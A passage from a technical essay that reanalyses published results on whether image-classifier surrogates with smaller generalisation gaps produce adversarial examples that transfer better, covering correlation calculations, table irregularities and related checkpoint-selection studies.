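| CIFAR-100 | AlexNet | 96.6% → 33.8% | 20.2% → 24.8% | 76.4 → 9.1 | 25.2% → 29.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Inception | 87.7% → 40.8% | 23.1% → 27.1% | 64.6 → 13.7 | 28.3% → 33.0% |
| SVHN | AlexNet | 84.8% → 62.4% | 54.1% → 59.4% | 30.7 → 3.0 | 21.1% → 25.6% |
| SVHN | Inception | 92.5% → 71.1% | 58.5% → 65.4% | 34.1 → 5.7 | 20.7% → 29.8% |

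The gap narrowed mostly because training accuracy fell by 21 to 63 points. Test accuracy rose by only 4 to 7 points.

In some settings, transfer rose even though test accuracy didn't. With FGM on CIFAR-10, early stopping cut Inception's training accuracy from 99.7% to 65.7%, left its test accuracy at 53%, and raised transfer to VGG-16 from 10.0% to 17.0%. Spectral normalisation of the same kind of surrogate lowered training accuracy from 99.8% to 83.0% and test accuracy from 53.2% to 51.1%, and raised transfer from 9.2% to 13.6%.

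These cases favour the gap over test error as a predictor of transfer. Test error stayed the same or rose slightly, so it can't explain the better transfer, whereas the gap shrank, as the hypothesis predicts. But test accuracy hardly changed, so the gap shrank almost entirely because training accuracy fell. The same results would also support the claim that adversarial examples transfer better from surrogates that fit their training images less closely.

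### Which gap Wang and Farnia measured

As noted earlier, the low test accuracies and a remark in the supplement suggest that Wang and Farnia measured accuracy on perturbed images. The supplement's tables also support this. They have one column for training accuracy and one for test accuracy, with no separate columns for clean images, and the reported gap is the difference between the two accuracies.

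The figures also change with the attack. For an unregularised Inception network on CIFAR-10, the test accuracy is 53.2% in the FGM row and 44.3% in the PGD row. A network has only one clean accuracy, but its accuracy under attack should be lower for PGD, the stronger attack. Separate training runs could also produce such a difference. Farnia and colleagues used the same shorthand in a 2018 paper, where a caption gives gains in "final test accuracies" that they describe in the text as improvements in adversarial test accuracy. Every gap in Wang and Farnia's tables is therefore very likely a robust generalisation gap.

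If so, we can infer little from the results about an attacker who downloads an ordinary network. Under a strong attack, a network without adversarial training misclassifies nearly every perturbed image, as ResNet-50 did in the ten-step experiment described earlier. This happens with both training and test images, so its robust gap is close to zero. All such networks would look equally good by this measure. The attacker could compare their clean gaps instead, but Wang and Farnia's tables don't include them.

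If test accuracy means accuracy under attack, regularisation usually made the surrogates harder to fool. This helps to answer the worry that transfer rates rose only because the surrogates had become easier to fool. With PGD and early stopping on CIFAR-10, the Inception surrogate's error on test images perturbed to fool it fell from 54.7% to 48.2%, while VGG-16's error on those images rose from 12.7% to 19.8%.

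### Checks on the result

Wang and Farnia repeated part of the experiment with the surrogate and target trained on the same images. The pattern held, apart from two entries that look like misprints, so it doesn't depend on splitting the data between the two models. For an Inception surrogate on CIFAR-10 with PGD, spectral normalisation narrowed the gap from 39.8 to 21.3 points and raised transfer to VGG-16 from 12.9% to 18.3%. For an AlexNet surrogate with FGM, early stopping narrowed the gap from 47.5 to 11.9 points and raised transfer from 8.4% to 13.2%.

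Another check used only the test images whose adversarial examples both the regularised and the unregularised surrogate classified correctly. This compares the two surrogates on the same images and removes every example that fooled either of them. For Inception on CIFAR-10 with PGD and the L2 budget, transfer to VGG-16 rose from 3.0% to 6.3% under spectral normalisation. Transfer rose in 31 of the 32 comparisons of this kind. The exception was PGD with the L∞ budget, where transfer from Inception to ResNet-18 fell from 18.1% to 16.2%. (The early-stopping version of this check repeats numbers from other tables, so it adds no evidence.)

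This is almost the reverse of the strict definition of transfer, which counts only examples that fool the surrogate. It is good evidence that regularisation changes the perturbations themselves and not just how often they fool the surrogate. An attacker would care more about the examples that did fool the surrogate, because those are the ones worth submitting to the target, but Wang and Farnia don't report a separate transfer rate for them.

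They also tried Inception surrogates without adversarial training. They don't name the dataset, but the figures for the adversarially trained surrogates are close to those for CIFAR-10. The table gives the rate at which adversarial examples made with PGD transfer to VGG-16.

| Surrogate's training | No regularisation | Spectral normalisation | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.4% | 6.2% | 11.3% |
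| Adversarial | 10.6% | 15.1% | 19.8% |

Regularisation also helped ordinary surrogates, and helped them more in relative terms. Wang and Farnia don't report these surrogates' generalisation gaps, though, so the check is evidence that regularisation helps but doesn't test the hypothesis about the gap.

The first column fits the hypothesis poorly. Adversarial training alone raised transfer from 2.4% to 10.6%, more than spectral normalisation did in either row. Yet Farnia and colleagues note that adversarially trained networks can have a far larger gap between training and test performance than ordinary ones. If the gap alone determined transfer, a change that widens it should have reduced transfer. So the gap is at best a guide for comparing surrogates trained in the same way.

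### Whether the gap is the cause

Wang and Farnia compared regularised and unregularised surrogates with the same architecture, data and perturbation budget, and the regularised surrogates' examples transferred better. Because they chose the regularisation themselves, the difference can't be due to researchers tending to regularise networks that already transfer well. The effect appeared on three datasets, with two surrogates and two targets, and survived most of the checks. Within this setting, regularising an adversarially trained surrogate makes its examples transfer better.

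The cause of the higher transfer rate is harder to establish, because Wang and Farnia did not set the gap directly. They set β or chose when to stop training, which changed the gap, the size of the weights, the fit to the training images and the shape of the loss around each test image. Any of these changes could have raised the transfer rate.

Their results for the full range of caps help to separate the possibilities. The table shows an AlexNet surrogate on CIFAR-10 attacked with FGSM.

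| Cap β | Training accuracy | Gap (points) | Transfer to VGG-16 | Transfer to ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 99.6% | 59.6 | 10.2% | 8.9% |
| 3 | 100% | 56.5 | 11.5% | 9.6% |
| 2 | 100% | 58.0 | 12.8% | 10.6% |
| 1.6 | 100% | 63.2 | 14.6% | 12.0% |
| 1.3 | 99.8% | 61.0 | 16.9% | 14.2% |
| 1 | 91.4% | 48.7 | 19.9% | 16.9% |

Tightening the cap always raises transfer but does not always shrink the gap. At β = 1.6 the gap is 3.6 points larger than without a cap, and transfer to VGG-16 is 4.4 points higher. Training accuracy can't explain the rise in transfer either, because it barely changes until β reaches 1. FGM with the L2 budget gives similar results. The gap is 50.5 points without a cap and 50.4 with β = 1.3, while transfer to VGG-16 rises from 8.9% to 13.2%. For the same surrogate on CIFAR-100, however, each tighter cap brought a smaller gap and a higher transfer rate. This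 difference is not visible in a main table that shows only the best cap for each surrogate.

The two kinds of regularisation also differ in how much transfer improves for a given reduction in the gap. For AlexNet on CIFAR-100 with FGM, spectral normalisation cut the gap by 14.7 points and raised transfer to VGG-16 from 25.8% to 34.2%. Early stopping cut the gap by 63.4 points but raised transfer only from 26.1% to 29.1%, so the surrogate with the smaller gap transferred less well.

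Input smoothness is a plausible alternative explanation for the spectral normalisation results, since capping the weights also limits how quickly the loss gradient can change. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that local roughness in the surrogate's loss harms transfer. Its attack replaces the gradient at the input with an average of the gradients around it. Only the attack is different, so the surrogate's training accuracy, test accuracy and gap stay the same. If transfer improves, a smaller gap isn't necessary for the improvement.

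Wang and Farnia also displayed 12 test images for which only the regularised surrogate's adversarial example had transferred. Its perturbations had sharper edges and less background noise than the unregularised surrogate's, and were concentrated on the centre of the image. Twelve images chosen because the attack transferred can't establish a general rule, but the observation fits an explanation in terms of the surrogate's gradients.

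FGM and PGD use only the surrogate's loss gradients at the test image and at points within the perturbation budget around it, so the gap can affect these attacks only through those gradients. If a surrogate were trained to memorise another 5,000 training images without changing those gradients, its training accuracy and its gap would grow, but the attacks would produce the same adversarial examples from the test images and fool the same targets. Narrowing the gap therefore helps an attacker only when the method that narrows it also changes the gradients in a way that improves transfer to the target.

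## How strong the correlation is on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN

Wang and Farnia present the gap and the transfer rate in tables and plots but don't give a correlation coefficient. The coefficients below are new calculations from figures in their supplement. For ten combinations of dataset, surrogate and attack, the supplement lists the gap and the transfer rate without a cap and with caps of 3, 2, 1.6, 1.3 and 1. (An eleventh combination largely duplicates another.) Each coefficient comes from these six points unless the text gives another number.

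With VGG-16 as the target, all ten correlation coefficients are negative, as the hypothesis predicts, and range from −0.50 to −0.97. However, four of the ten correlations disappear or change sign without the most tightly capped surrogate, and the correlation across the three datasets combined is slightly positive.

### One coefficient, step by step

The Pearson correlation r compares each surrogate's gap g and transfer rate t with the averages ḡ and t̄:

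r = Σ(gᵢ − ḡ)(tᵢ − t̄) / √( Σ(gᵢ − ḡ)² · Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² )

The correlation coefficient is −1 if the points lie exactly on a falling line, +1 if they lie exactly on a rising one, and near 0 if there is no straight-line relationship. For an Inception surrogate on CIFAR-10, attacked with FGM under the L2 budget, the average generalisation gap is 43.88 points and the average transfer rate is 10.47%.

| Cap β | Gap (points) | Transfer to VGG-16 (%) | Gap minus average | Transfer minus average | Product |
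|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 46.6 | 9.2 | +2.72 | −1.27 | −3.44 |
| 3 | 44.5 | 9.0 | +0.62 | −1.47 | −0.90 |
| 2 | 45.8 | 8.7 | +1.92 | −1.77 | −3.39 |
| 1.6 | 48.8 | 9.9 | +4.92 | −0.57 | −2.79 |
| 1.3 | 45.6 | 12.4 | +1.72 | +1.93 | +3.32 |
| 1 | 32.0 | 13.6 | −11.88 | +3.13 | −37.23 |

The products add up to −44.43. The squared differences add up to 179.8 for the gap and 20.75 for transfer, so r = −44.43 / √(179.8 × 20.75) = −0.73.

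The last row, the β = 1 surrogate, contributes 37.23 of the 44.43. Without it, and with the averages recalculated, r is +0.03. The other five surrogates have gaps between 44.5 and 48.8 points, and transfer shows no clear trend within that range. The β = 1 surrogate's gap is 12.5 points below the nearest of these, so this one point largely determines the slope of the fitted line. If its transfer rate had been 8% instead of 13.6%, with the other five unchanged, r would have been +0.48.

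The β = 1 result may still be correct, but the −0.73 mostly compares one heavily regularised surrogate with five others, so it doesn't show that each reduction in the gap brings more transfer. The +0.03 isn't good evidence against the hypothesis either. The five remaining gaps differ by at most 4.3 points, and Wang and Farnia give a range of ±1.9 points for this surrogate's gap without a cap and ±3.1 points with β = 1. Errors of that size could hide a real trend.

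### All ten combinations

The last two columns of the next table use the same data to show how well the gap and the cap rank the 15 possible pairs of the six surrogates. The gap ranks a pair correctly if the surrogate with the smaller gap has the higher transfer rate, and the cap ranks it correctly if the more tightly capped surrogate has the higher rate. Guessing would get about half of the pairs right.

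| Dataset | Surrogate | Attack | r, all six | r, without β = 1 | Pairs the gap ranks correctly | Pairs the cap ranks correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Inception | FGM, L2 | −0.73 | +0.03 | 9 | 12 |
| CIFAR-10 | Inception | PGD, L2 | −0.96 | −0.85 | 13 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Inception | FGSM, L∞ | −0.95 | −0.91 | 11 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10 | Inception | PGD, L∞ | −0.97 | −0.93 | 14 | 13 |
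| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | FGM, L2 | −0.64 | +0.16 | 9 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | FGSM, L∞ | −0.50 | +0.59 | 8 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | PGD, L∞ | −0.78 | −0.53 | 12 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Inception | FGM, L2 | −0.52 | −0.92 | 11 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 | AlexNet | FGM, L2 | −0.95 | −0.90 | 15 | 15 |
| SVHN | Inception | FGM, L2 | −0.64 | +0.22 | 9 | 14 |

Support for the hypothesis is strongest with AlexNet on CIFAR-100, where the gap ranks every pair correctly and the coefficient hardly changes when β = 1 is excluded. Support is also strong for three of the four attacks on the CIFAR-10 Inception surrogate, but these attacks share an architecture, a dataset and a set of caps, so their results aren't independent confirmations. With AlexNet and FGSM on CIFAR-10, the five surrogates other than β = 1 show the opposite pattern, in which larger gaps go with higher transfer.

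CIFAR-100 Inception is unusual because the β = 1 surrogate weakens the correlation. This surrogate has the smallest gap, 48.4 points, but its adversarial examples transfer to VGG-16 only 25.0% of the time, compared with 26.8% for the surrogate without a cap. The β = 1.3 surrogate has a larger gap, 55.8 points, and its examples transfer best, at 31.3%.

A correlation computed from only six points can be strongly affected by chance. By a standard approximation, a coefficient of −0.73 from six randomly sampled points has a 95% interval from about −0.97 to +0.20. The interval is only a rough guide here, because Wang and Farnia chose the caps rather than sampling surrogates at random, but it is wide enough that the difference between −0.64 and −0.78 could easily be due to chance.

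The gap ranks 111 of the 150 pairs correctly, and the cap ranks 129. The β = 1 surrogate has the smallest gap in every series, so both measures rank the 50 pairs that include it identically, and 48 of those rankings are correct. Among the other 100 pairs, the gap ranks 63 correctly, with one tie, and the cap ranks 81. The gap does better than the cap in three of the ten series, including both series for PGD with the L∞ budget. But if spectral normalisation increased transfer by shrinking the gap, the gap should normally predict transfer at least as well as the cap does. The overall result fits better with the smoothness explanation.

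Test accuracy isn't a good replacement for the gap either. Its correlation with transfer is −0.74 in the worked CIFAR-10 example, where less accurate surrogates tended to transfer better, and +0.10 in the SVHN series.

### Surrogates with similar gaps

Surrogates with nearly the same gap can have quite different transfer rates. On CIFAR-10, two AlexNet surrogates with caps of 1.3 and 3 both have a gap of 50.4 points under FGM, but their transfer rates to VGG-16 are 13.2% and 9.8%. On SVHN, two Inception surrogates have gaps of 36.2 points (β = 1.3) and 37.3 points (no cap), but their transfer rates are 22.3% and 13.4%.

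In some pairs of surrogates, the one with the larger generalisation gap clearly transfers better, contrary to the hypothesis. On SVHN, the Inception surrogate with β = 1.6 has a gap of 42.6 points, and its adversarial examples transfer to VGG-16 20.2% of the time. The surrogate with β = 3 has a smaller gap (35.8 points) and higher test accuracy (64.2% against 57.3%), but its examples transfer only 12.1% of the time. For this surrogate and attack, Wang and Farnia give ranges of ±1.5 points for the transfer rate without a cap and ±1.8 with β = 1. If the ranges for the intermediate caps are similar, the difference of 8.1 points is too large to dismiss as noise.

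Wang and Farnia's main table leaves out most of the intermediate surrogates, the ones whose generalisation gap poorly predicts how well their adversarial examples transfer.

### Pooling the datasets

The main table has 12 rows for each dataset, covering two surrogates, three L2 attacks, and training with and without spectral normalisation. The correlation is negative within each dataset but slightly positive over all 36 rows.

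| Rows | Average gap (points) | Average transfer to VGG-16 | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 42 | 12% | −0.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | 65 | 30% | −0.89 |
| SVHN | 27 | 23% | −0.99 |
| All three | 45 | 22% | +0.13 |

This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. CIFAR-100 has by far the largest gaps and the highest transfer rates. In the combined data, this difference between datasets outweighs the negative trend within each one.

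Despite this reversal, the gap can be useful for ranking surrogates, because an attacker targeting a CIFAR-10 classifier won't choose between CIFAR-10 and SVHN surrogates. However, the same gap doesn't always mean the same transfer rate. With PGD, the normalised AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and the unregularised Inception on SVHN both have gaps of 34.2 points, but their transfer rates are 16.2% and 19.3%. An unregularised AlexNet on CIFAR-100 has a gap of 78.9 points and a transfer rate of 22.9%.

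The number of classes probably explains part of the difference. Each CIFAR-100 network had about 250 training images per class, compared with 2,500 for CIFAR-10. A surrogate can memorise that few images and still do badly on new ones, which gives it a large gap. CIFAR-100 also has several kinds of tree among its classes, so an attack succeeds if it makes the target classify a maple as an oak. More classes can therefore increase both the gap and the transfer rate, even if the gap has no effect on transfer. But the number of classes can't explain why transfer was nearly twice as high on SVHN as on CIFAR-10, since both have ten.

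The targets may also be more fragile on some datasets than on others, and differences between targets can greatly change the transfer rate. Katzir and Elovici also tested the MNIST examples described earlier on 100 random forests, which classify by combining many decision trees. With the same surrogate, and therefore the same generalisation gap, the average transfer rate was 8% against the original convolutional targets and 74% against the forests. Testing Wang and Farnia's targets with random noise of the same size as the attack would give some idea of their fragility, but the tables don't include this test.

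The L2 budget also differs between datasets. It scales with the average L2 norm of a dataset's images, so the permitted change is larger for datasets whose images have larger pixel values.

Pooling attacks can make the correlation look stronger. On the CIFAR-10 Inception surrogates, all four attacks combined give r = −0.89, but FGM with the L2 budget gives only −0.73 on its own. Without a cap, switching PGD from the L2 to the L∞ budget lowers accuracy on the perturbed training images from 95.1% to 70.8% and narrows the gap from 50.8 to 18.4 points, while transfer to VGG-16 rises from 10.4% to 41.9%. The gap is very likely a robust generalisation gap, measured on perturbed images, so the choice of attack affects both the gap and transfer. A fair comparison of surrogates therefore has to use the same attack for all of them.

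### Irregularities in the tables

In Wang and Farnia's supplement, the FGM results for AlexNet and Inception on SVHN are identical to three decimal places in five of six rows, including both accuracies and both transfer rates, which is unlikely to happen by chance. The shared figures without a cap (99.1% training accuracy, 61.8% test accuracy and 13.4% transfer to VGG-16) are much closer to the Inception figures in the early-stopping table (99.8%, 61.9% and 13.6%) than to the AlexNet ones (94.9%, 57.6% and 15.7%). The shared rows may therefore belong to Inception, so the table of ten combinations leaves out AlexNet on SVHN.

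A single row can change the sign of these coefficients. Without β = 1, the Inception and AlexNet figures share four of their five points and differ only at β = 3, but the correlation is +0.22 for Inception and −0.21 for AlexNet. The −0.99 for SVHN in the main table stays the same to two decimal places without the second copy of the FGM rows.

In the experiments where surrogate and target shared a training set, the supplement gives a transfer rate of 0.995 for an unregularised Inception surrogate attacked with FGM on CIFAR-10. The rate for the other target is 0.108, and a similar surrogate in the next table has rates of 0.010 and 0.108. Values close to 0.1 would fit both tables, so the most likely explanation is a misplaced decimal point or a missing zero. If 0.995 were correct, spectral normalisation would have reduced transfer from 99.5% to 17.6%.

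In the early-stopping check on jointly correct images, the VGG-16 column repeats the values from the equivalent table for spectral normalisation, and the ResNet-18 column repeats the ordinary early-stopping rates for VGG-16. These repeats don't affect any of the coefficients above.

The CIFAR-100 Inception series may also contain a mistake. ResNet-18 has the higher transfer rate in four of the six rows and VGG-16 in the other two, always by about 3 to 4 points. If the columns were swapped by mistake in those four rows, correcting them changes the VGG-16 coefficient from −0.52 to −0.82. Averaging the two targets gives −0.79 whether or not the columns were swapped. This series therefore probably supports the hypothesis somewhat more strongly than the VGG-16 column suggests.

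### What a useful predictor would have to do

Research on predicting generalisation itself offers a suitable standard for judging this correlation. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) looks for measures that rise with generalisation error in every training environment. It counts how often a measure ranks two networks in the wrong order, and uses the result from the worst environment because an average can hide complete failures. No measure passed this test across both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, although some were fairly reliable in 90% of the SVHN environments.

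The gap ranks 74% of pairs correctly overall, but by that standard its worst series matters more. In that series, AlexNet with FGSM on CIFAR-10, it ranks 8 of 15 pairs correctly, about as many as guessing would. The standard is stricter than an attacker needs, because a predictor that usually picks a better surrogate still has some value. But an attacker who can't tell whether a new case resembles the best series or the worst one can't rely on the gap.

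In *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (2023), Kim, Park and colleagues trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10, varying eight choices that included the architecture, training method, batch size and early stopping. They tested which properties of a network correlate with its robust generalisation gap, which ranged from 0 to 70 points across the networks. They didn't measure transfer, but their results show how much a correlation can depend on which networks a researcher includes.

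They used Kendall's rank correlation, the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in reverse order, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 to +1. The average loss on perturbed training images had one of the strongest correlations with the gap, −0.78 over all the networks. When they varied only the training method, the average coefficient was −0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.15. When they varied only the architecture, it was −0.59, with a standard deviation of 0.52, so the strength of the relationship depended heavily on the other training choices. (Some of that spread is unavoidable, because each comparison involved only three architectures.)

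Other properties were useful only within groups of similar networks. One measure of total weight size had a correlation of 0.18 with the gap across all the networks and 0.37, on average, among networks with the same architecture. Its values were roughly 50 to 100 for ResNet-18 and 140 to 200 for a much larger network, so comparing the two mostly shows which is bigger. The thickness of the decision boundary predicted the gap well for networks trained with basic adversarial training, but poorly for those trained with two variants, TRADES and MART. The same problem appeared in RobustBench, a public collection of robust models, where another weight measure on CIFAR-100 had a correlation of 0.09 with the gap overall and 0.55 within a single architecture.

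Two of the findings bear on Wang and Farnia's explanation. The product of the layers' largest singular values, the basis of L_w in Theorem 1, had a correlation of only −0.13 with the robust gap, and Kim and colleagues found no condition under which this correlation was strong. A small robust gap in a downloaded network therefore isn't a sign of small singular values. This doesn't contradict the smaller gaps that Wang and Farnia obtained with β = 1, because Kim and colleagues did not impose caps.

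Kim and colleagues also found that networks whose outputs changed less under attack tended to have larger robust gaps, with a correlation of −0.45 between the change in output and the gap. Stable outputs are related to input smoothness but aren't the same. If smoother surrogates transfer better, and if smoothness correlates with stable outputs, then a smaller gap could correlate with less transfer among networks like these. Kim and colleagues didn't test the networks as surrogates, so we can't tell from these data whether it does.

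A correlation from a small sample is uncertain even when the networks vary widely. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* concludes that surrogate robustness hardly matters, based on correlations between −0.5 and 0.5, each from only ten surrogates. With ten points, a coefficient of 0.5 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.86, so the result doesn't rule out a fairly strong relationship.

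Differences between surrogates also have to be larger than those that arise by chance in training. Katzir and Elovici trained 102 VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting weights. They used two as surrogates and the other 100 as targets, and made 10,000 adversarial examples on each surrogate with matching attack settings. In 80% of the comparisons, the two surrogates' examples had the same outcome, either both fooling the target or both failing. Many examples fooled no target, and when Katzir and Elovici excluded those, agreement fell to 27%.

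The two surrogates could still have had similar overall transfer rates, because each might have fooled the targets on different images. The low agreement therefore limits predictions about individual examples more than predictions about averages. The attack also searches along the surrogate's decision boundary and produces examples very close to it, so its results are probably more sensitive to small differences between networks than those of FGM with its full budget.

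For average rates, the experiment would require training many surrogates at each cap from different starting weights, then measuring the gap and transfer rate of each. It could show whether surrogates with the same cap but different gaps also differ in transfer, which a series with only one set of figures per cap cannot show.

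## Gap and transfer over the course of one training run

Checkpoints from a single training run, which are copies of the network's weights saved at successive epochs, provide a more closely matched set of surrogates. They share an architecture, a training set and a random starting point, but the later ones usually have larger generalisation gaps because training accuracy keeps climbing after test accuracy has levelled off. If smaller gaps go with better transfer, examples made on earlier checkpoints should fool more targets, at least among checkpoints saved after the network has learned the task.

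Several studies have found that a model's generalisation gap and how well its adversarial examples transfer change together during a training run. It's harder to tell whether the gap causes the change in transfer, because other things change during the run too, including the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights.

### Undertrained surrogates

Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, trained five convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 for 90 epochs, dividing the learning rate by ten at epochs 30 and 60. They made adversarial examples from every other checkpoint, with an L∞ budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), and tested them on separately trained networks with the same five architectures.

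They call the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss of the run fully trained, and earlier checkpoints with higher validation loss undertrained. Standard early stopping would pick their fully trained checkpoint, so undertraining means stopping even sooner.

The targets correctly classified 22% to 35% of the examples made with iterative FGSM on a fully trained ResNet-18, but only 2% to 6% of those made on the best undertrained checkpoint. Miller and Vosoughi chose the best of about 45 checkpoints after seeing the results. This selection favours undertraining a little, but it can't explain differences of 20 to 30 points. For all but one of their attacks, the same checkpoint was best for every target. An attacker could therefore find it by trying the examples on other networks, without measuring the generalisation gap.

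The effect also appeared on ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Undertraining a DenseNet-121 surrogate lowered a ResNet-18 target's accuracy under attack from 17.1% to 5.3%. MobileNetV2 was an exception, since its undertrained and fully trained checkpoints were about equally good surrogates.

Miller and Vosoughi attribute the exception to the curvature of the loss around each test image, a measure of input smoothness. In the other four architectures, curvature had a local minimum at the epoch whose adversarial examples transferred best, but in MobileNetV2 it had no local minimum. They don't report training accuracy, so readers can't check whether MobileNetV2's gap also behaved differently.

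Undertraining didn't improve transfer when both the surrogate and the target were adversarially trained and robust to iterative attacks. Wang and Farnia found that early stopping helped adversarially trained surrogates, but their targets were ordinary networks, which may explain the difference.

Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2021), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, attacked five target models with adversarial examples made on successive checkpoints of a ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, transfer rose sharply in the first epochs and then declined gradually. They plot this result without giving numbers, and their supplement shows a similar curve for ImageNet.

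Benz and colleagues explain this by arguing that networks learn mainly robust features first, and that relying on these makes a network a better surrogate. Features are patterns in an image that a network uses to classify it. A robust feature still indicates the right class after a small adversarial perturbation, while a non-robust feature is useful on clean images but can easily be made to indicate the wrong class. To test the order of learning, Benz and colleagues built images whose robust features indicated one class and whose non-robust features indicated another. Within a few epochs the network was following the robust features about 80% of the time, but later it mostly followed the non-robust ones.

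They also trained surrogates without batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales a network's internal activations. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, leaving it out raised average transfer to five other architectures from 69.1% to 88.7% with iterative FGSM, but lowered test accuracy from 76.5% to 71.6%. A less accurate network can therefore be a better surrogate for reasons other than training time.

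### Choosing checkpoints by their gap

Neither of these studies used the gap to choose a surrogate. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model's Training* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest attempt to do so. Its hypothesis is close to Wang and Farnia's but applies only to checkpoints with reasonably high validation accuracy. The surrogates had ordinary rather than adversarial training, so the gap in question is almost certainly the clean generalisation gap.

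Write gₜ for the gap at checkpoint t, with validation accuracy in place of test accuracy. Each of the N checkpoints gets an importance score, and the scores add up to 1:

pₜ = exp(−k·gₜ) / Σᵢ exp(−k·gᵢ)

Li and colleagues set k to 1. They discard every checkpoint whose validation accuracy is below 60% of the final value, so if the final network reaches 90%, a checkpoint needs at least 54%. Without this floor, an untrained network would get one of the highest scores because its gap is about zero. They rank the remaining checkpoints by importance and select from the top until the scores add up to 98%.

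The scores depend on whether the gap is in percentage points or a fraction, which the formula doesn't specify. For example, two checkpoints could have gaps of 2 and 10 in percentage points, which are 0.02 and 0.10 as fractions.

| Unit of the gap | exp(−g) for the smaller gap | exp(−g) for the larger gap | Ratio | Shares of importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points (2 and 10) | 0.135 | 0.000045 | 2,981 | 99.97% and 0.03% |
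| Fractions (0.02 and 0.10) | 0.980 | 0.905 | 1.08 | 52% and 48% |

Li and colleagues report that the top 40 of about 100 checkpoints held nearly all the importance. If gaps were written as fractions, they would lie between −1 and 1, so with k = 1 no checkpoint could score more than e² ≈ 7.4 times as high as another, and the top 40 of 100 could hold at most 83% of the total. If gaps were instead in percentage points, and 40 checkpoints had gaps of 2 points while the other 60 had gaps of 10, the first 40 would hold 99.95%. Li and colleagues must therefore have used percentage points or an equivalent scaling.

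The attack is a ten-step iterative FGSM with an L∞ budget of 16/255. At each step, it averages the loss gradients of all the selected checkpoints with equal weight, regardless of their scores. Ranking by importance is the same as ranking by gap, so the exponential only determines how many checkpoints pass the 98% cut.

The next table shows average transfer rates on ImageNet against four convolutional networks and four vision transformers. The ordinary ensemble averages the gradients of four finished networks, two from each family. LGV continues training a finished network at a high learning rate and collects 40 variants of it.

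| Attack | Surrogates | Convolutional targets | Transformer targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | four finished networks | 52.4% | 37.6% |
| LGV | variants of ResNet-18 | 85.2% | 29.1% |
| Low-gap checkpoints | ResNet-18 | 89.1% | 33.3% |
| Low-gap checkpoints | ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer | 40.7% | 45.9% |
| Low-gap checkpoints | ResNet-18 and ViT-Tiny | 91.1% | 61.8% |

Adversarial examples made with checkpoints from one ResNet-18 transferred far better to convolutional targets than those made with the ordinary ensemble, but slightly worse to transformers. Adding checkpoints from a small transformer raised transfer to the transformer targets by 28.5 points. A small gap evidently doesn't make up for using a surrogate from a different architecture family from the target.

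On CIFAR-10, the attack used 40 checkpoints of a ResNet-18 and fooled four convolutional targets 99.9% of the time on average, compared with 91.7% for an ordinary ensemble of four networks. Much of that advantage came from the number of surrogates, since an ordinary ensemble of 40 finished networks reached 98.2%. Li and colleagues don't report the same comparison for ImageNet, where the attack's advantage was much larger.

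### What else changes between checkpoints

To test their hypothesis directly, Li and colleagues ranked the ImageNet checkpoints by importance and attacked with progressively larger groups, starting with the highest-ranked. Transfer rose as they added checkpoints with high scores and fell when they added the last 40. They take this to confirm that a small gap improves transfer.

The rise is weak evidence because adding surrogates to an ensemble usually helps, regardless of their gaps. The fall is more informative because it happened despite the extra surrogates. It suggests that the last 40 checkpoints were worse surrogates, but not that their larger gaps were the reason.

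Li and colleagues trained for 100 epochs and divided the learning rate by ten every 30. If the gap grew at every epoch, the 40 checkpoints with the largest gaps would be epochs 61 to 100, all after the second cut. The 40 with the smallest gaps would be epochs 1 to 40 (or slightly later, given the accuracy floor), mostly before the first cut. Ranking by gap would then be the same as ranking by epoch, and the experiment couldn't distinguish the effect of a small gap from that of a short training time or a high learning rate. They also tested groups of checkpoints rather than single ones, so the results give no correlation between individual surrogates' gaps and their transfer rates.

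An ablation (a test that replaces one part of a method to see how much that part contributes) compared selection by gap with two kinds of random selection. These are the ImageNet results with a ResNet-18 surrogate.

| Selection of checkpoints | Convolutional targets | Transformer targets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, Gaussian distribution | 68.5% | 20.2% | 44.4% |
| Random, uniform distribution | 80.8% | 27.8% | 54.3% |
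| By gap | 89.1% | 33.3% | 61.2% |

(The text of the paper gives 48.9% as the Gaussian average, which doesn't match the figures in its own table.)

Selecting by gap was 6.9 points better on average than drawing checkpoints uniformly at random. But a uniform draw takes many checkpoints from late in training, so any rule that favoured early epochs might have done as well. Li and colleagues didn't try evenly spaced checkpoints or the first 40 above the accuracy floor. The second comparison matters most, because an attacker would have no reason to calculate the gap if the first 40 did just as well.

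Li and colleagues also varied the training conditions on CIFAR-10, which could have separated the effect of the gap from that of the epoch, but nearly every result was too close to 100% to show a difference. The method's transfer rate was 99.8% with a learning rate that declined smoothly instead of in steps, and 98.4% with only 5,000 training images, a tenth of the usual number. A smaller training set normally makes the gap open up sooner, so under the hypothesis the best checkpoints should also come earlier, but the paper reports only the transfer rate of the selected group, not which epochs transferred best.

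### Learning-rate cuts and sharpness

In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) separated the effect of the epoch from that of the learning rate. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs, dividing the learning rate by ten at epochs 50 and 100, and attacked ten target models with an L∞ budget of 4/255. For every target, transfer was highest between epochs 51 and 55, just after the first learning-rate cut.

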